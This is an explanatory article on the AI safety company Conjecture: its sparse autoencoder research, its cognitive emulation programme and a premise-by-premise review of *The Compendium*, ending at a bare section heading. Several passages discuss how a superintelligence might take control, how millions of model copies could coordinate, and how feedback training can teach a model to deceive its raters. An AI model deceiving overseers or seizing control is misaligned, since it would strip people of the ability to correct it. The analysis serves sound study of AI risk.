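# Conjecture, The Compendium and the move from alignment research to public campaigning

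## Conjecture's beginnings and its interpretability research

Conjecture was a London company that worked on artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022 to do technical research. Its leaders moved gradually towards political campaigning, beginning with advocacy in 2023. At the end of October 2024, Leahy and Alfour published *The Compendium* with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi. In it they argue that companies are racing to build AI nobody can control and that the race has to end by political means. The company still published a technical roadmap after *The Compendium*. By March 2026 it was closing, and Leahy had joined ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group led by Miotti that seeks a ban on developing superintelligence.

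Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, sometimes called "ASI" or "godlike AI" in this debate, is AI far more capable than humans across most domains. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and activations to try to work out what computations it performs. This could improve safety because engineers who understood a network's workings might catch deception or bad goals before anyone relied on the system.

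Leahy, Black and much of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a loose collective of volunteers who build large language models and release them openly. In their announcement of 8 April 2022, *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, the founders said they aimed to scale up alignment research. Their backers included Sam Bankman-Fried, Andrej Karpathy, John and Patrick Collison, Daniel Gross, Nat Friedman and Arthur Breitman. The founders had no product yet. They made Conjecture a for-profit company because they thought this would let them raise money quickly and choose their own research. They kept full control, with Leahy in the only board seat. Conjecture expected AGI to come soon and from machine learning methods already in use, so existing language models were the natural thing to study. The initial research directions listed on the forum LessWrong were new ways of reasoning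 about language models, interpretability that scales, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

### Why one neuron activates for several concepts

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, each the activation of one neuron. Trying to interpret each neuron separately mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading explanation called superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons.

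Suppose a model with two neurons must represent legal language, cooking and French. It can use the direction (1, 0) for legal language, (0, 1) for cooking and (−0.6, −0.8) for French. The first neuron's value changes for both legal language and French, and the second neuron's for both cooking and French, so neither has a single meaning. Researchers call the three directions features. If only one feature is present, the model can still distinguish it from the others. If legal language and French appear together, their sum is (0.4, −0.8), and the signals partly cancel. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks do pack features this way when the features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and that doing so causes this kind of interference.

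Conjecture's interpretability team first tried using polytopes instead of neurons as the unit of analysis. Many networks divide the space of possible activations into polytopes, regions within which the network acts as a single linear function. The team found less polysemanticity in polytopes than in neurons, but it had no clear account of how to use them to interpret a network. In Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the founders called the idea's practical utility "negligible".

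### The sparse autoencoder report

The next attempt went much further. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Standard methods for extracting features find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, which is no use when features outnumber dimensions. The three researchers instead trained a small second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first:

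- Encode: h = ReLU(Wx + b)
- Decode: x̂ = Dh
- Minimise: ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖h‖₁

Here x is the list of activations. W, b and D are numbers that training adjusts, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The list h is longer than x and has one entry for each candidate feature. The columns of D are the directions of those features. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of h multiplied by a constant α, and it pushes most entries to zero. The researchers fixed every column of D at length one because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging D.

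In the two-neuron model, French at strength 2 gives x = (−1.2, −1.6). If the rows of W and the columns of D are both the three feature directions and b is zero, then Wx = (−1.2, −1.6, 2), ReLU gives h = (0, 0, 2), and decoding returns exactly (−1.2, −1.6). If b is instead (1.8, 2.4, 1), the code is h = (0.6, 0.8, 3), which also decodes to (−1.2, −1.6) but looks like a mixture of all three concepts. Reconstruction error alone cannot distinguish the two codes. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first code and 0.44 for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct one.

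It was unclear whether this would work at scale, and the researchers were mildly surprised that it did. They built artificial data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, some more common than others and some tending to occur together. Then they checked whether the autoencoder had found these directions without being shown them. To score it, they matched each true feature with the learned feature closest to it in angle and averaged the similarities, so that 1 is a perfect score. Recovery was almost complete when the penalty α was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3 and the dictionary (the set of learned features) had one to eight times as many features as the data. When the penalty was too small, the autoencoder still reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong features, as in the second code above.

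Real language models were harder to test because nobody knows their true features, so the team used the artificial data to work out indirect signs of success. One was "dead" entries in h that never activate, which suggest that the dictionary has more entries than it needs. Another was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, on the reasoning that there are many ways to be wrong and only one to be right. The tests gave unclear results on a six-layer model with 31 million parameters. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead entries, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. From this the team drew a "very weak, tentative" estimate of more than 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. They warned that, if the estimate was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models had. They were already wondering whether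 it would be better to build networks without superposition.

Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because readers gave it too much weight, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training. The same review lists other flaws: the learned features are probably too fine-grained, they may not be the ones the network uses, and the method doesn't show how features interact. The penalty also biases the result. A reader pointed out that if the right value of h is 2 and the loss is (h − 2)² + h, the loss is lowest at h = 1.5.

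The idea spread quickly. Outside researchers replicated the artificial-data result, and in their write-up they listed other replications by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai. Sharkey then supervised the work of Huben and colleagues, while an Anthropic team used much the same method in a parallel paper. Anthropic had already been working on similar lines, and Sharkey estimated that the report added between 0.1 and 4 months of progress that would not otherwise have happened.

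### Secrecy, an incubator and the company's own verdict

The early work also included the essay "Simulators", by a writer using the name janus. It proposed that a model like GPT is best thought of as a simulator, which can produce many different characters in text without itself having any one character's goals. The essay was popular, but according to the retrospective, experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful, and the founders thought they had spent too many months on it.

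They also worried that good research could do harm. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered information that would bring AGI sooner if it spread, which the company assumed alignment research would occasionally turn up by accident. Staff had to label every project secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, and only named groups about a private one. The policy limited sharing even among colleagues because, if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them do is only 21%. Anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders, would lose their job. Even telling outsiders that the company was interested in a published technique for faster training counted as a leak. EleutherAI's culture was much more open, although Leahy maintained that EleutherAI had never released everything either. Four months later,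 the founders knew of no other organisation that had publicly adopted a similar policy.

Refine, an incubator that Shimi ran, aimed to produce researchers with radically new approaches to alignment. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 on that aim. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were close to established ones. The others were still developing an agenda, had moved into building up the field, or felt they needed more training. All five said they would highly recommend the programme. Shimi partly blamed recruitment, because advertising on the usual forums had not reached new kinds of people. Conjecture planned no second round.

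In the retrospective of 23 November 2022, which is unusually harsh for a company's account of itself, the founders wrote that most of their work so far had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They said they had spent months making their research legible to funders, and had polished papers when they should have been running quick experiments. They planned to publish faster and accept rougher work. The sparse autoencoder report, the company's most influential piece of research, came out under this new policy a few weeks later. Sharkey has since cited the report as partial vindication of publishing early.

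In the retrospective, the founders also said that they had started out "dismissive that coordination was tractable" but that their opinion had since shifted a lot. This change matters for Conjecture's later campaigning, although by coordination they meant workshops and debates among researchers and conversations with sceptical engineers, rather than lobbying governments.

### Leahy's case against relying on interpretability

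In 2023, Conjecture turned to a design programme called cognitive emulation. In March of that year, Leahy gave a talk at MIT on why mechanistic interpretability might not make AGI safe. The written summary, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023), has two main points.

The first is technical. An AGI will act on its surroundings, learn as it goes and move much of its thinking outside the network, into notes, tools and other programs. Even a perfect map of the weights would not be enough to predict it, because that would also require a model of its environment and of how it learns and reflects on itself. One commenter on the talk objected that fetching data from outside would be too slow, and that an AGI would do better to improve its own network. The reply was that "AGI isn't magic", with an admission that this was a crux and might be wrong. Another commenter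 noted that AI systems could already write and run their own software and call on other companies' systems. The evidence favours Leahy on this point, since AI agents now commonly work through tools and outside memory. Reading the network may still be useful, but it leaves a good deal out.

The second point is political and explains the "net danger". Leahy expected most interpretability results to make AI more capable, because companies have every incentive to use such gains and little incentive to submit to monitoring. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and thought it was then more useful as "a safety-washing tool" than as protection against catastrophe. The summary gives no worked example of a capability gain. A commenter on a similar essay, Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), suggested that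 if engineers could translate a network into a simple, readable program, they would have a faster and leaner version of the same AI, and could use the savings to build a bigger one.

In a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, Richard Ngo objected to this whole way of judging research. Ngo argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and that interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning. Charbel-Raphaël answered that this "proves too much", because the same defence would cover any research direction. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Ngo's narrower claim about interpretability. In a later note on the essay, Charbel-Raphaël had become more hopeful about the field, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still saw big problems with them.

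### How researchers rate sparse autoencoders now

Later findings have been less favorable. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard quality scores are broadly similar for trained language models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a network learned.

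In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. A linear probe is about the simplest tool available, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples of a single concept. The team paused its fundamental work on sparse autoencoders.

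In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders to detect misleading correlations and poor-quality data, and found that simple methods did about as well. This weakens the argument that autoencoders might turn up surprises, whereas probes find only what researchers already know to look for. The paper did not rule out other uses. Its results fit Leahy's low estimate of what the research would do for safety, but they are not evidence for his other claim, that it would speed up capabilities.

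Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that he had moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in mechanistic interpretability to a "high chance of medium big deal". By the end of that year his team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's new focus as work on concrete safety problems, with measurable progress on test tasks. The doubts now extend beyond one method. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) report "mounting concern" that much of the field's output has had no practical impact, though, as their title indicates, they think it could.

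Researchers are still working on sparse autoencoders, and some are again using artificial data, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did at first. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial data with up to hundreds of thousands of features, some correlated and some nested inside others, as "poodle" is inside "dog". The researchers built this data because the true features of a real language model are still unknown.

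## Cognitive emulation and the end of the research programme

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, was Conjecture's plan to build AI that people could understand from the start, instead of trying to interpret a network after training it. Leahy and Alfour set it out in *Cognitive Emulation* in February 2023. They wanted "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A bounded system's makers can limit and state its possible abilities and effects before they run it, so its goals, unlike those of an aligned AGI, don't have to be perfect. Leahy and Alfour thought bounded systems would be far simpler to build, and hoped such systems could then do much of the research needed to align superintelligence.

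### The conditions

Conjecture wanted machines that reasoned as humans do, so that they would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and it listed several conditions for this.

Engineers would have to build the system from parts they understood. A part could be ordinary code or a neural network, as long as it behaved as described and did nothing else unnoticed. Leahy and Alfour compared this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default. A programmer who wants to bypass the checks has to label that code "unsafe", so everyone knows where the danger is.

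The system should also contain as little "Magic" as possible, their word for computation that works without anyone knowing how. They accepted that a useful system would need some, but said developers should record where it was and why they had used it.

A cognitive emulation system's abilities should not change suddenly. Users discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release, and Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to know in advance when a system was about to go beyond what they were familiar with.

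Cognitive emulations (CoEms) were meant to stay within the human range of ability. Laws and workplaces are built around the limits of what one person can do, and a system within the same limits would tend to fail in ways that institutions can handle. Leahy and Alfour proposed as a test that any arrangement should work about as it did before if CoEms replaced the people in it. They thought that people have long experience of how human thinking goes wrong, not that humans were inherently safe.

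Finally, users should be able to give the system new tasks, much as an employer can with workers. Leahy and Alfour expected to achieve this without copying human emotions and desires. A careless or malicious user could still cause a disaster.

A cognitive emulation, or CoEm, would reproduce the logic of human thought, unlike what the economist Robin Hanson calls an "em", which simulates a person's physical brain. People might trust an em because they trusted the copying process, but the em itself would still be a black box. They would trust a CoEm because they could inspect it. Inspecting a CoEm would also differ from supervising the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. That written reasoning may not match the process that led to the answer, whereas a CoEm's visible steps would have to be the ones that produced the result.

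### A task in inspectable steps

Suppose a company wants to find invoices it has paid twice. It could hand all its invoices to a language model and ask for the duplicates, but nobody would know how the model had chosen them. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, from April 2023, sketches an alternative: a coordinating model that has deliberately not learned to code writes specifications in plain English, and a person or a specialised model builds the software. For the invoices, the steps might be:

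1. The coordinating model writes a rule: two invoices are duplicates if they have the same supplier and amount and their dates are at most seven days apart.
2. An accountant reads the rule and approves or changes it.
3. A coding model turns the rule into a short program.
4. Engineers test the program on invoices that staff have already sorted by hand.
5. The program reads the company's records and prints a list. It has no permission to make or cancel payments.

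The rule would wrongly flag every invoice from a cleaning firm that charges £200 a week. The accountant can spot this in step 2 and require the invoice numbers to match as well. The tests may also catch it, and the permissions in step 5 prevent the program from moving money even if everyone misses the mistake.

Most of the thinking, though, happens in step 1, inside an opaque model. Nobody can see why it chose seven days, and approving this rule gives the accountant little idea of what the model would write for a harder task. The design limits what the model can do to the company much more tightly than it limits what the model can think of. If a far more capable model wrote specifications thousands of pages long, a reviewer could easily overlook an error or a deliberate trap.

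### Whether anyone could set the bounds

Many readers complained that Leahy and Alfour had not explained how to do any of this. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* said it sounded like "a wish", and others asked for a single concrete research path. Another commenter pointed out that splitting a system into parts does not by itself make it easier to interpret or redirect, and that Conjecture would have to show that it did for a specific design.

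Human-like thinking may not be easy to inspect either. A commenter who played chess at a modest level reported looking only a few moves ahead and mostly using "an entirely opaque intuition", built up through puzzles and games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, seemed to play similarly. If that is right, a machine that was good at chess for the same reasons humans are would contain a lot of Magic. Leahy and Alfour had conceded in a footnote that much human intuition counts as Magic, but offered no method for replacing it.

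Owners who understand a system now might also be unable to predict what it will be able to do later. In *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023) observed that someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain would still not know what it could do at thirty. Charlotte, who took part in their discussion, thought the real issue was how quickly a system's error rate falls as it learns, and that this would be about as hard to predict for an understandable AI as for any other. Leahy told Orpheus16 and NicholasKees that they had asked "great questions" and that Conjecture planned to answer them in a post within a couple of weeks. Mikhail Samin later asked whether Conjecture still planned to.

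Scale is a harder problem. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* argued that a single human-level system running at human speed offers little that a company couldn't get by hiring someone, but that a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system. They would do a million years of human work in one year. Each might stay within the human range while the group far exceeded it, and experience with human institutions would then be a poor guide.

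Leahy accepted part of this in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* quotes his prediction that someone could easily make a CoEm superhuman by "changing variables", "and then you die". Safety depended on "a responsible user, who follows the exact protocol". A footnote to the original proposal makes a similar correction, that CoEms would "allow the user to limit" them rather than limit themselves. The limit is therefore a setting that protects people only while whoever controls the system leaves it unchanged.

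A commenter with a background in neuroscience was more hopeful, because operators could edit a CoEm's connections, wipe its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times. But developers can also do all of this with ordinary neural networks, so any advantage of CoEms would have to come from understanding their parts better.

In a later exchange, a critic warned that Conjecture was building tools first and leaving the hard part, a theory that predicts how such systems behave, until last. A defender replied that the classic alignment problems would probably dissolve with better engineering. For instance, whether an AGI's goals stay stable as it reflects on itself would become another question about predicting what a piece of software does. The defender called this speculative. It also assumes that engineers can learn to make such predictions, which the critics doubted.

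### Whether it could compete

Leahy and Alfour admitted that their path to AGI was the slower one. They compared it to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which took a great deal of specialised human work and was still far weaker than AlphaZero. One commenter recalled that AI researchers had tried something similar before deep learning and had got nowhere until they "decided to switch to Magic".

The commenter with the neuroscience background liked the idea but thought there was no time for it. They estimated that the project would take 10 to 15 years and that mainstream machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous within about five. Finishing in two or three years might take hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Conjecture had raised about $10 million. Another reader replied that in the sequencing of the human genome, a competitor started almost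 seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. The comparison doesn't help Conjecture much, because that competitor had a faster method, while Leahy and Alfour expected their own to be slower.

The remaining option was to slow everyone else down. The same neuroscience-trained commenter was frustrated that Conjecture had not mentioned the need to buy time, and suggested measures such as monitoring computing power. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees asked whether the plan would work only if governments stopped people from training systems with Magic.

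### Whether success would speed up the race

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy described a plan to use a working CoEm to produce "massive amounts of economic value" and to offer people whatever they wanted if they agreed not to build AGI. Conjecture would also "fuse with one or more national governments" to keep the system secure.

*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* raises two problems with this and warns that CoEm might turn out to be "just another horse entering the race". Even if nothing leaked, news that a new design worked would encourage others to copy it, perhaps without its precautions. Outsiders would also have to trust that a locked-away system was safe, as they already do with black-box models.

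Conjecture evidently took the danger seriously too. It withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful AI, which makes sense only if those details might have helped them. As a result, nobody outside the company could check whether the bounds would hold.

### Cognitive software

Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that Conjecture had grown from 7 people to 20 by February 2024. On its website, the company offered customers AI workflows in language they could read, edit and correct.

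In December 2024 the founders published a broader plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). They defined cognitive software as the sort of instructions an intern could follow from a sheet of paper but that nobody can yet write as ordinary code. They wanted developers to build it as carefully as other engineers build aircraft. As a warning, they retold a former employee's account of Oracle's database, whose code is so tangled that engineers who change one line have to run millions of tests over several days. They argued that AI was worse because Oracle's engineers can at least test small pieces separately, and because AI developers can make a neural network more capable by adding data without understanding it any better.

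The roadmap, which also appeared on LessWrong as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, had five phases. Only the first two had produced anything the public could use. Tactics was an online platform where a developer could call a language model in one line of code and immediately have a working web service. Leahy and Alfour built it because poor infrastructure had slowed their research more than a lack of ideas had. CTAC, a programming language that ran on Tactics, was "an early proof of concept".

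Leahy and Alfour modelled CTAC partly on Ltac, a language for writing proofs in the proof checker Coq. In Ltac, a single keyword tries a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. They wanted equally simple commands for language models, including one that would make a system review its own recent steps. Coq, however, checks every finished proof, so a bad step wastes time but can't establish a false theorem. Nothing comparable can certify that a language model's summary or judgement is right. A language like CTAC controls when the model runs and what happens to its output, but it doesn't make the model itself any less opaque.

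That month Conjecture also published guides to using Tactics to build a text-based game and a clone of the web game Infinite Craft. The guides showed that the platform worked, but they didn't test whether anyone could bound a capable system.

In the third phase, developers would combine many small programs without losing track of them. The example was Voyager, another group's system, in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them for harder tasks. Voyager stores what it learns as code, which people can read. Leahy and Alfour warned that a version with free use of a computer would by default be "quite unsafe", since nothing would limit what it learned. They proposed that people review the code before it runs, watch it running and study the record afterwards. Even in Minecraft, Voyager's library had become untidy, with sensible programs like "craftChest" next to others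 like "mineFiveCoalOresV2". This problem was still unsolved, although Conjecture had built some debugging tools that it had not yet released.

In the fourth phase, developers would train a model on one piece of knowledge at a time, check how it had generalised and undo the change if something went wrong. Ideally they would start with an "empty language model" that had learned patterns but no facts. Conjecture couldn't afford to build one, so it worked on adjusting existing models. Leahy and Alfour called this research highly speculative. They reported "significant progress" on it but gave no results.

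The last phase was cognitive emulation itself. One milestone would be to turn the tricks mathematicians pass on by word of mouth into reusable programs. Leahy and Alfour said they had already done a fair amount of work on this phase, but an account of what human cognition is and how to achieve it would "have to wait for another day". Almost two years after the proposal, they had still not publicly answered its critics' main question.

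They had, however, largely answered the question about government action. Their roadmap assumed that humanity would make "the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI", so the engineering programme could succeed only if a political one did. For the politics, they referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a separate policy plan.

In March 2026, fifteen months after the roadmap, Leahy announced in *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, on the blog Expedition to the Far Lands, that the project was coming to an end. Leahy, who until then had an advisory role at ControlAI, was becoming its US director.

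## The argument of The Compendium, premise by premise

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues write in *The Compendium* that if companies build AI that outsmarts humanity, "it would be game over". They wrote it for readers who know nothing about AI, and to collect arguments that had been scattered across blog posts and interviews. They called it a living document and asked critics to point out where the argument lost them. Many did, and most of their detailed objections concern the first version, from October 2024.

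The argument has six premises:

1. Developers grow modern AI from data instead of writing it line by line, so they don't understand it.
2. No known barrier will stop progress before superintelligence.
3. A far more capable system would take control of the future from humans.
4. Alignment is too hard for present methods and present effort.
5. Ideology and competition keep the companies racing.
6. Rules that take effect only after someone has observed a danger will come too late.

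The Compendium concludes that humanity must stop the race and put AI under global governance. The first four premises describe the danger, and the last two explain why Leahy and his co-authors expect existing plans to fail. Someone could agree that the danger is real and still prefer a different remedy.

### Grown, not written

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, published on 22 November 2024, Leahy described training as growing a program on top of a huge pile of data. Unlike with ordinary software, he said, developers can make a neural network more capable without understanding it any better. He and Alfour drew the same contrast in their roadmap the following month. An AI company's evaluations only sample how the whole network behaves.

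Few researchers would dispute this, and their trouble with sparse autoencoders supports it. The consequences are less clear. The interviewer, Gus Docker, pointed out that these hidden faults had not stopped OpenAI from selling a useful product. Leahy answered that people can tolerate mistakes from a chatbot that they could not tolerate from a system that controls armies or governments.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that interpretability is "neither sufficient nor necessary for alignment". One reader of *The Compendium* observed that governments cannot read their generals' thoughts or choose how they were brought up, yet most countries don't suffer constant coup attempts. Not understanding a system makes its safety hard to guarantee, but is not in itself a reason to expect disaster.

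### No known barrier

Leahy and his co-authors believe that AI progress depends more on resources than on new insights. Since there is no formal theory of intelligence, they think the best guide is the trend of AI continuing to pass human benchmarks.

Leahy gave the Future of Life Institute an example of what a theory would provide. Computer scientists can prove that any method of sorting 1,000 items by comparing pairs needs at least about 8,500 comparisons in the worst case. Nobody can prove anything similar about how much intelligence it takes to drive a car. The "scaling laws" that companies use to plan training runs predict a model's average error on its training task, but not what the model will be able to do.

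Instead of proposing a theory of intelligence, Leahy argues that intelligence consists of many smaller tasks and that machines are getting better at all of them. He defines AGI as a system that can do everything a human can do at a computer. Such a system could do AI research, and developers could copy it onto millions of chips, so he expects superintelligence to follow in "six months or less".

Docker objected that self-driving cars had seemed close for years because the last few percent of reliability were the hardest. Leahy replied that if a technology has taken 100 years to cover 3 of the 100 units it needs, the rest will take more than 3,000 years at a steady pace, but just over ten if the total doubles every two years. This shows how badly people can misjudge an exponential trend, but it assumes that the remaining tasks lie on the same curve as the finished ones, which is what Docker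 was questioning. Without a theory, nobody can show either that a barrier exists or that one doesn't.

Events since then have mostly supported *The Compendium*'s argument. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Senior figures at several leading companies have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. How fast superintelligence would follow is still unknown.

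The first version named electricity as the most likely obstacle in the near term but understated how much AI uses. It said the data centres that train modern AI consume as much as up to 1,000 American households. A reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 121,000 households. The original figure made more sense as the energy for a single training run, although training Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about as much as 3,800 households use in a year. The authors promised to check. They also accepted a correction to their example of falling costs, which had compared $43,000 for training a large version of GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 for training a version less than a tenth of the size. Training the large version now cost about $250, still far less than in 2019.

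### Whether a more capable system would take control

Leahy and colleagues compare superintelligence to humans, who have driven many species extinct without hating them. They expect AI to reshape the world while "indifferent to our fate". A reader replied that the analogy also supports the opposite conclusion, because as people learned more, they began to create nature reserves and even try to bring back the mammoth.

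Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, quantified this kind of comparison using measures such as the share of land that humans have modified and the average decline in wildlife populations. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean was about 6% and their weighted geometric mean was 0.0141%, so the choice of average changes the result by a factor of more than 400. The history of other species is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't justify anything close to certainty.

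The authors' second comparison is with chess. In the first version they put the odds of an average player, rated 1200, against a grandmaster rated 2500 at one in a million, and the odds against the best chess program, rated 3600, at essentially zero. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which a player's expected score against a stronger opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between their ratings. Against the grandmaster the gap is 1,300 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^3.25), or about 1 in 1,800. Against the program the gap is 2,400, which gives 1/(1 + 10^6), or about one in a million. The authors' figure therefore fits the program and not the grandmaster. An expected score is also not quite a chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A score of 1 in 1,800 could mean one win in 1,800 games or two draws and no wins. The formula is only a rough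 guide for gaps this large in any case.

The correction doesn't affect the main point, that a large enough gap in skill leaves the weaker player almost no chance. It is less clear that the world resembles chess. One reader objected that chess is perfectly predictable, whereas reality is chaotic, so tiny measurement errors can ruin any forecast. *Superintelligence is not omniscience* includes a reply to this kind of objection. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the next shot is still controllable, without predicting its whole path, and people likewise prepare for whatever weather comes. This is a good answer, because intelligence helps to control events as well as predict them. But the analogy has another weakness, which is that chess players start with equal pieces, while humans would start with the advantage of owning the data centres and the power stations.

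Skill at one task might not transfer to others either. *The bullseye framework* uses the example of Bobby Fischer, whose conspiracy theories did not harm his chess. Training removes the flaws that matter for a system's main job and may leave others, so an AGI could be brilliant at its work but bad at conquest. The reply is that companies may well train AI in strategic planning, in getting people to do things and in controlling physical systems, which are much of what a takeover would require. This reply is stronger for AI agents that carry out long projects for their users than for a chess program.

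#### Coups and copies

The first version also appealed to a rule that powerful entities control weaker ones. The reader who raised the example of generals thought this plainly false, since armies could overthrow most civilian governments and seldom do. Another reader answered that an army is not a single agent. A general who ordered a coup would need thousands of people to obey, and many would report the order instead.

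A third reader used this answer to argue against *The Compendium*. People who imagine that "the AI" will seize power, the reader argued, may be treating a billion copies of some future model as one agent, when the copies would have the same trouble organising and keeping secrets as human plotters. The copies might do better to work within the law, acquiring wealth and rights as institutions adapted to them.

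Others replied that copies could cooperate much more easily. They could share the same weights and very similar values, and a developer could change all of them at once. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects that companies will be able to run millions of instances of one model, working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Identical weights don't guarantee identical goals in every situation, but human conspirators have nothing comparable, which makes the objection much weaker.

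The idea of a lawful transition is easier to defend, but it offers limited comfort. The reader who proposed it accepted that AI would probably end up with most of the world's wealth and power, but suggested that humans might keep up by enhancing their minds, or keep a place through trade and legal tradition. A critic answered that trade protects people only while their labour is worth something. Once it is cheaper to build another AI than to pay a human, the owners of AI will want people's land and resources but not their work. Humans would then depend on the systems' goodwill, so their safety would again depend on alignment. Leahy expects a takeover to be "very confusing" and not necessarily a dramatic coup, with strange events in markets and politics that nobody can explain until it is too late.

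*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* includes the opposite thesis, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. *The Compendium* is weak on this point. Several readers said that it showed why an indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous, but not why a superintelligence would be indifferent. Today's chatbots seem to know a good deal about human values, so it is unclear why a small difference in values should grow into a fatal one as the systems become more powerful. *The Compendium*'s authors said they had heard this complaint, especially from technical readers, and were improving the section.

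### Whether alignment is too hard

The Compendium argues that alignment would take billions or trillions of dollars and breakthroughs worthy of Nobel Prizes. Leahy's own account of the difficulty starts with training by feedback, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A dog that has already eaten may still beg for a second breakfast because begging gets results. Similarly, a model may learn to do whatever earns approval, including deceiving the person who gives it.

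He told the Future of Life Institute that developers could in principle solve alignment step by step. They would have to stop after every new model until they understood it completely, as a chemist working with explosives makes sure each experiment is safe before trying it. In practice, he said, companies take the largest step they think they can get away with.

The Compendium's first version dismissed much current safety training as "whack-a-mole" that hides bad behaviour without removing its cause. One reader asked for evidence, since models do seem to carry good behaviour over to new situations. Another, who had co-written a paper on the subject, replied that chatbots which refuse to explain how to do something harmful will often do it when given tools to act as agents. But the first reader noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still refused in 85% of cases. Safety training evidently carries over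 to some extent, though an 85% refusal rate would be far too low for a system that could do irreversible damage.

Companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research. The first version of *The Compendium* compared humans checking this work to preschoolers reviewing a million Einsteins. One reader thought the real situation would be less extreme, more like smart scientists reviewing somewhat smarter ones who had to show all their unfinished thinking and pass tests in many unusual situations. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy closer to *The Compendium*'s, in which an eight-year-old has to hire someone to run a company. The child might get the candidates to criticise one another and then only have to check simple facts.

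This works if the candidates compete honestly and their disagreements come down to facts a child can check. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that alignment isn't like that, because people can't tell which proposed solutions are right. A wrong theory of how a superintelligence will behave might look fine until someone builds one. Stepwise oversight therefore depends on the steps being small. If AI research speeds up as much as Leahy expects, reviewers will have little time between generations.

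In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review is some evidence for the fourth premise as a description of present methods, but it doesn't show that the problem will remain unsolved, and METR did not find that the models were dangerous.

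### Why the companies race

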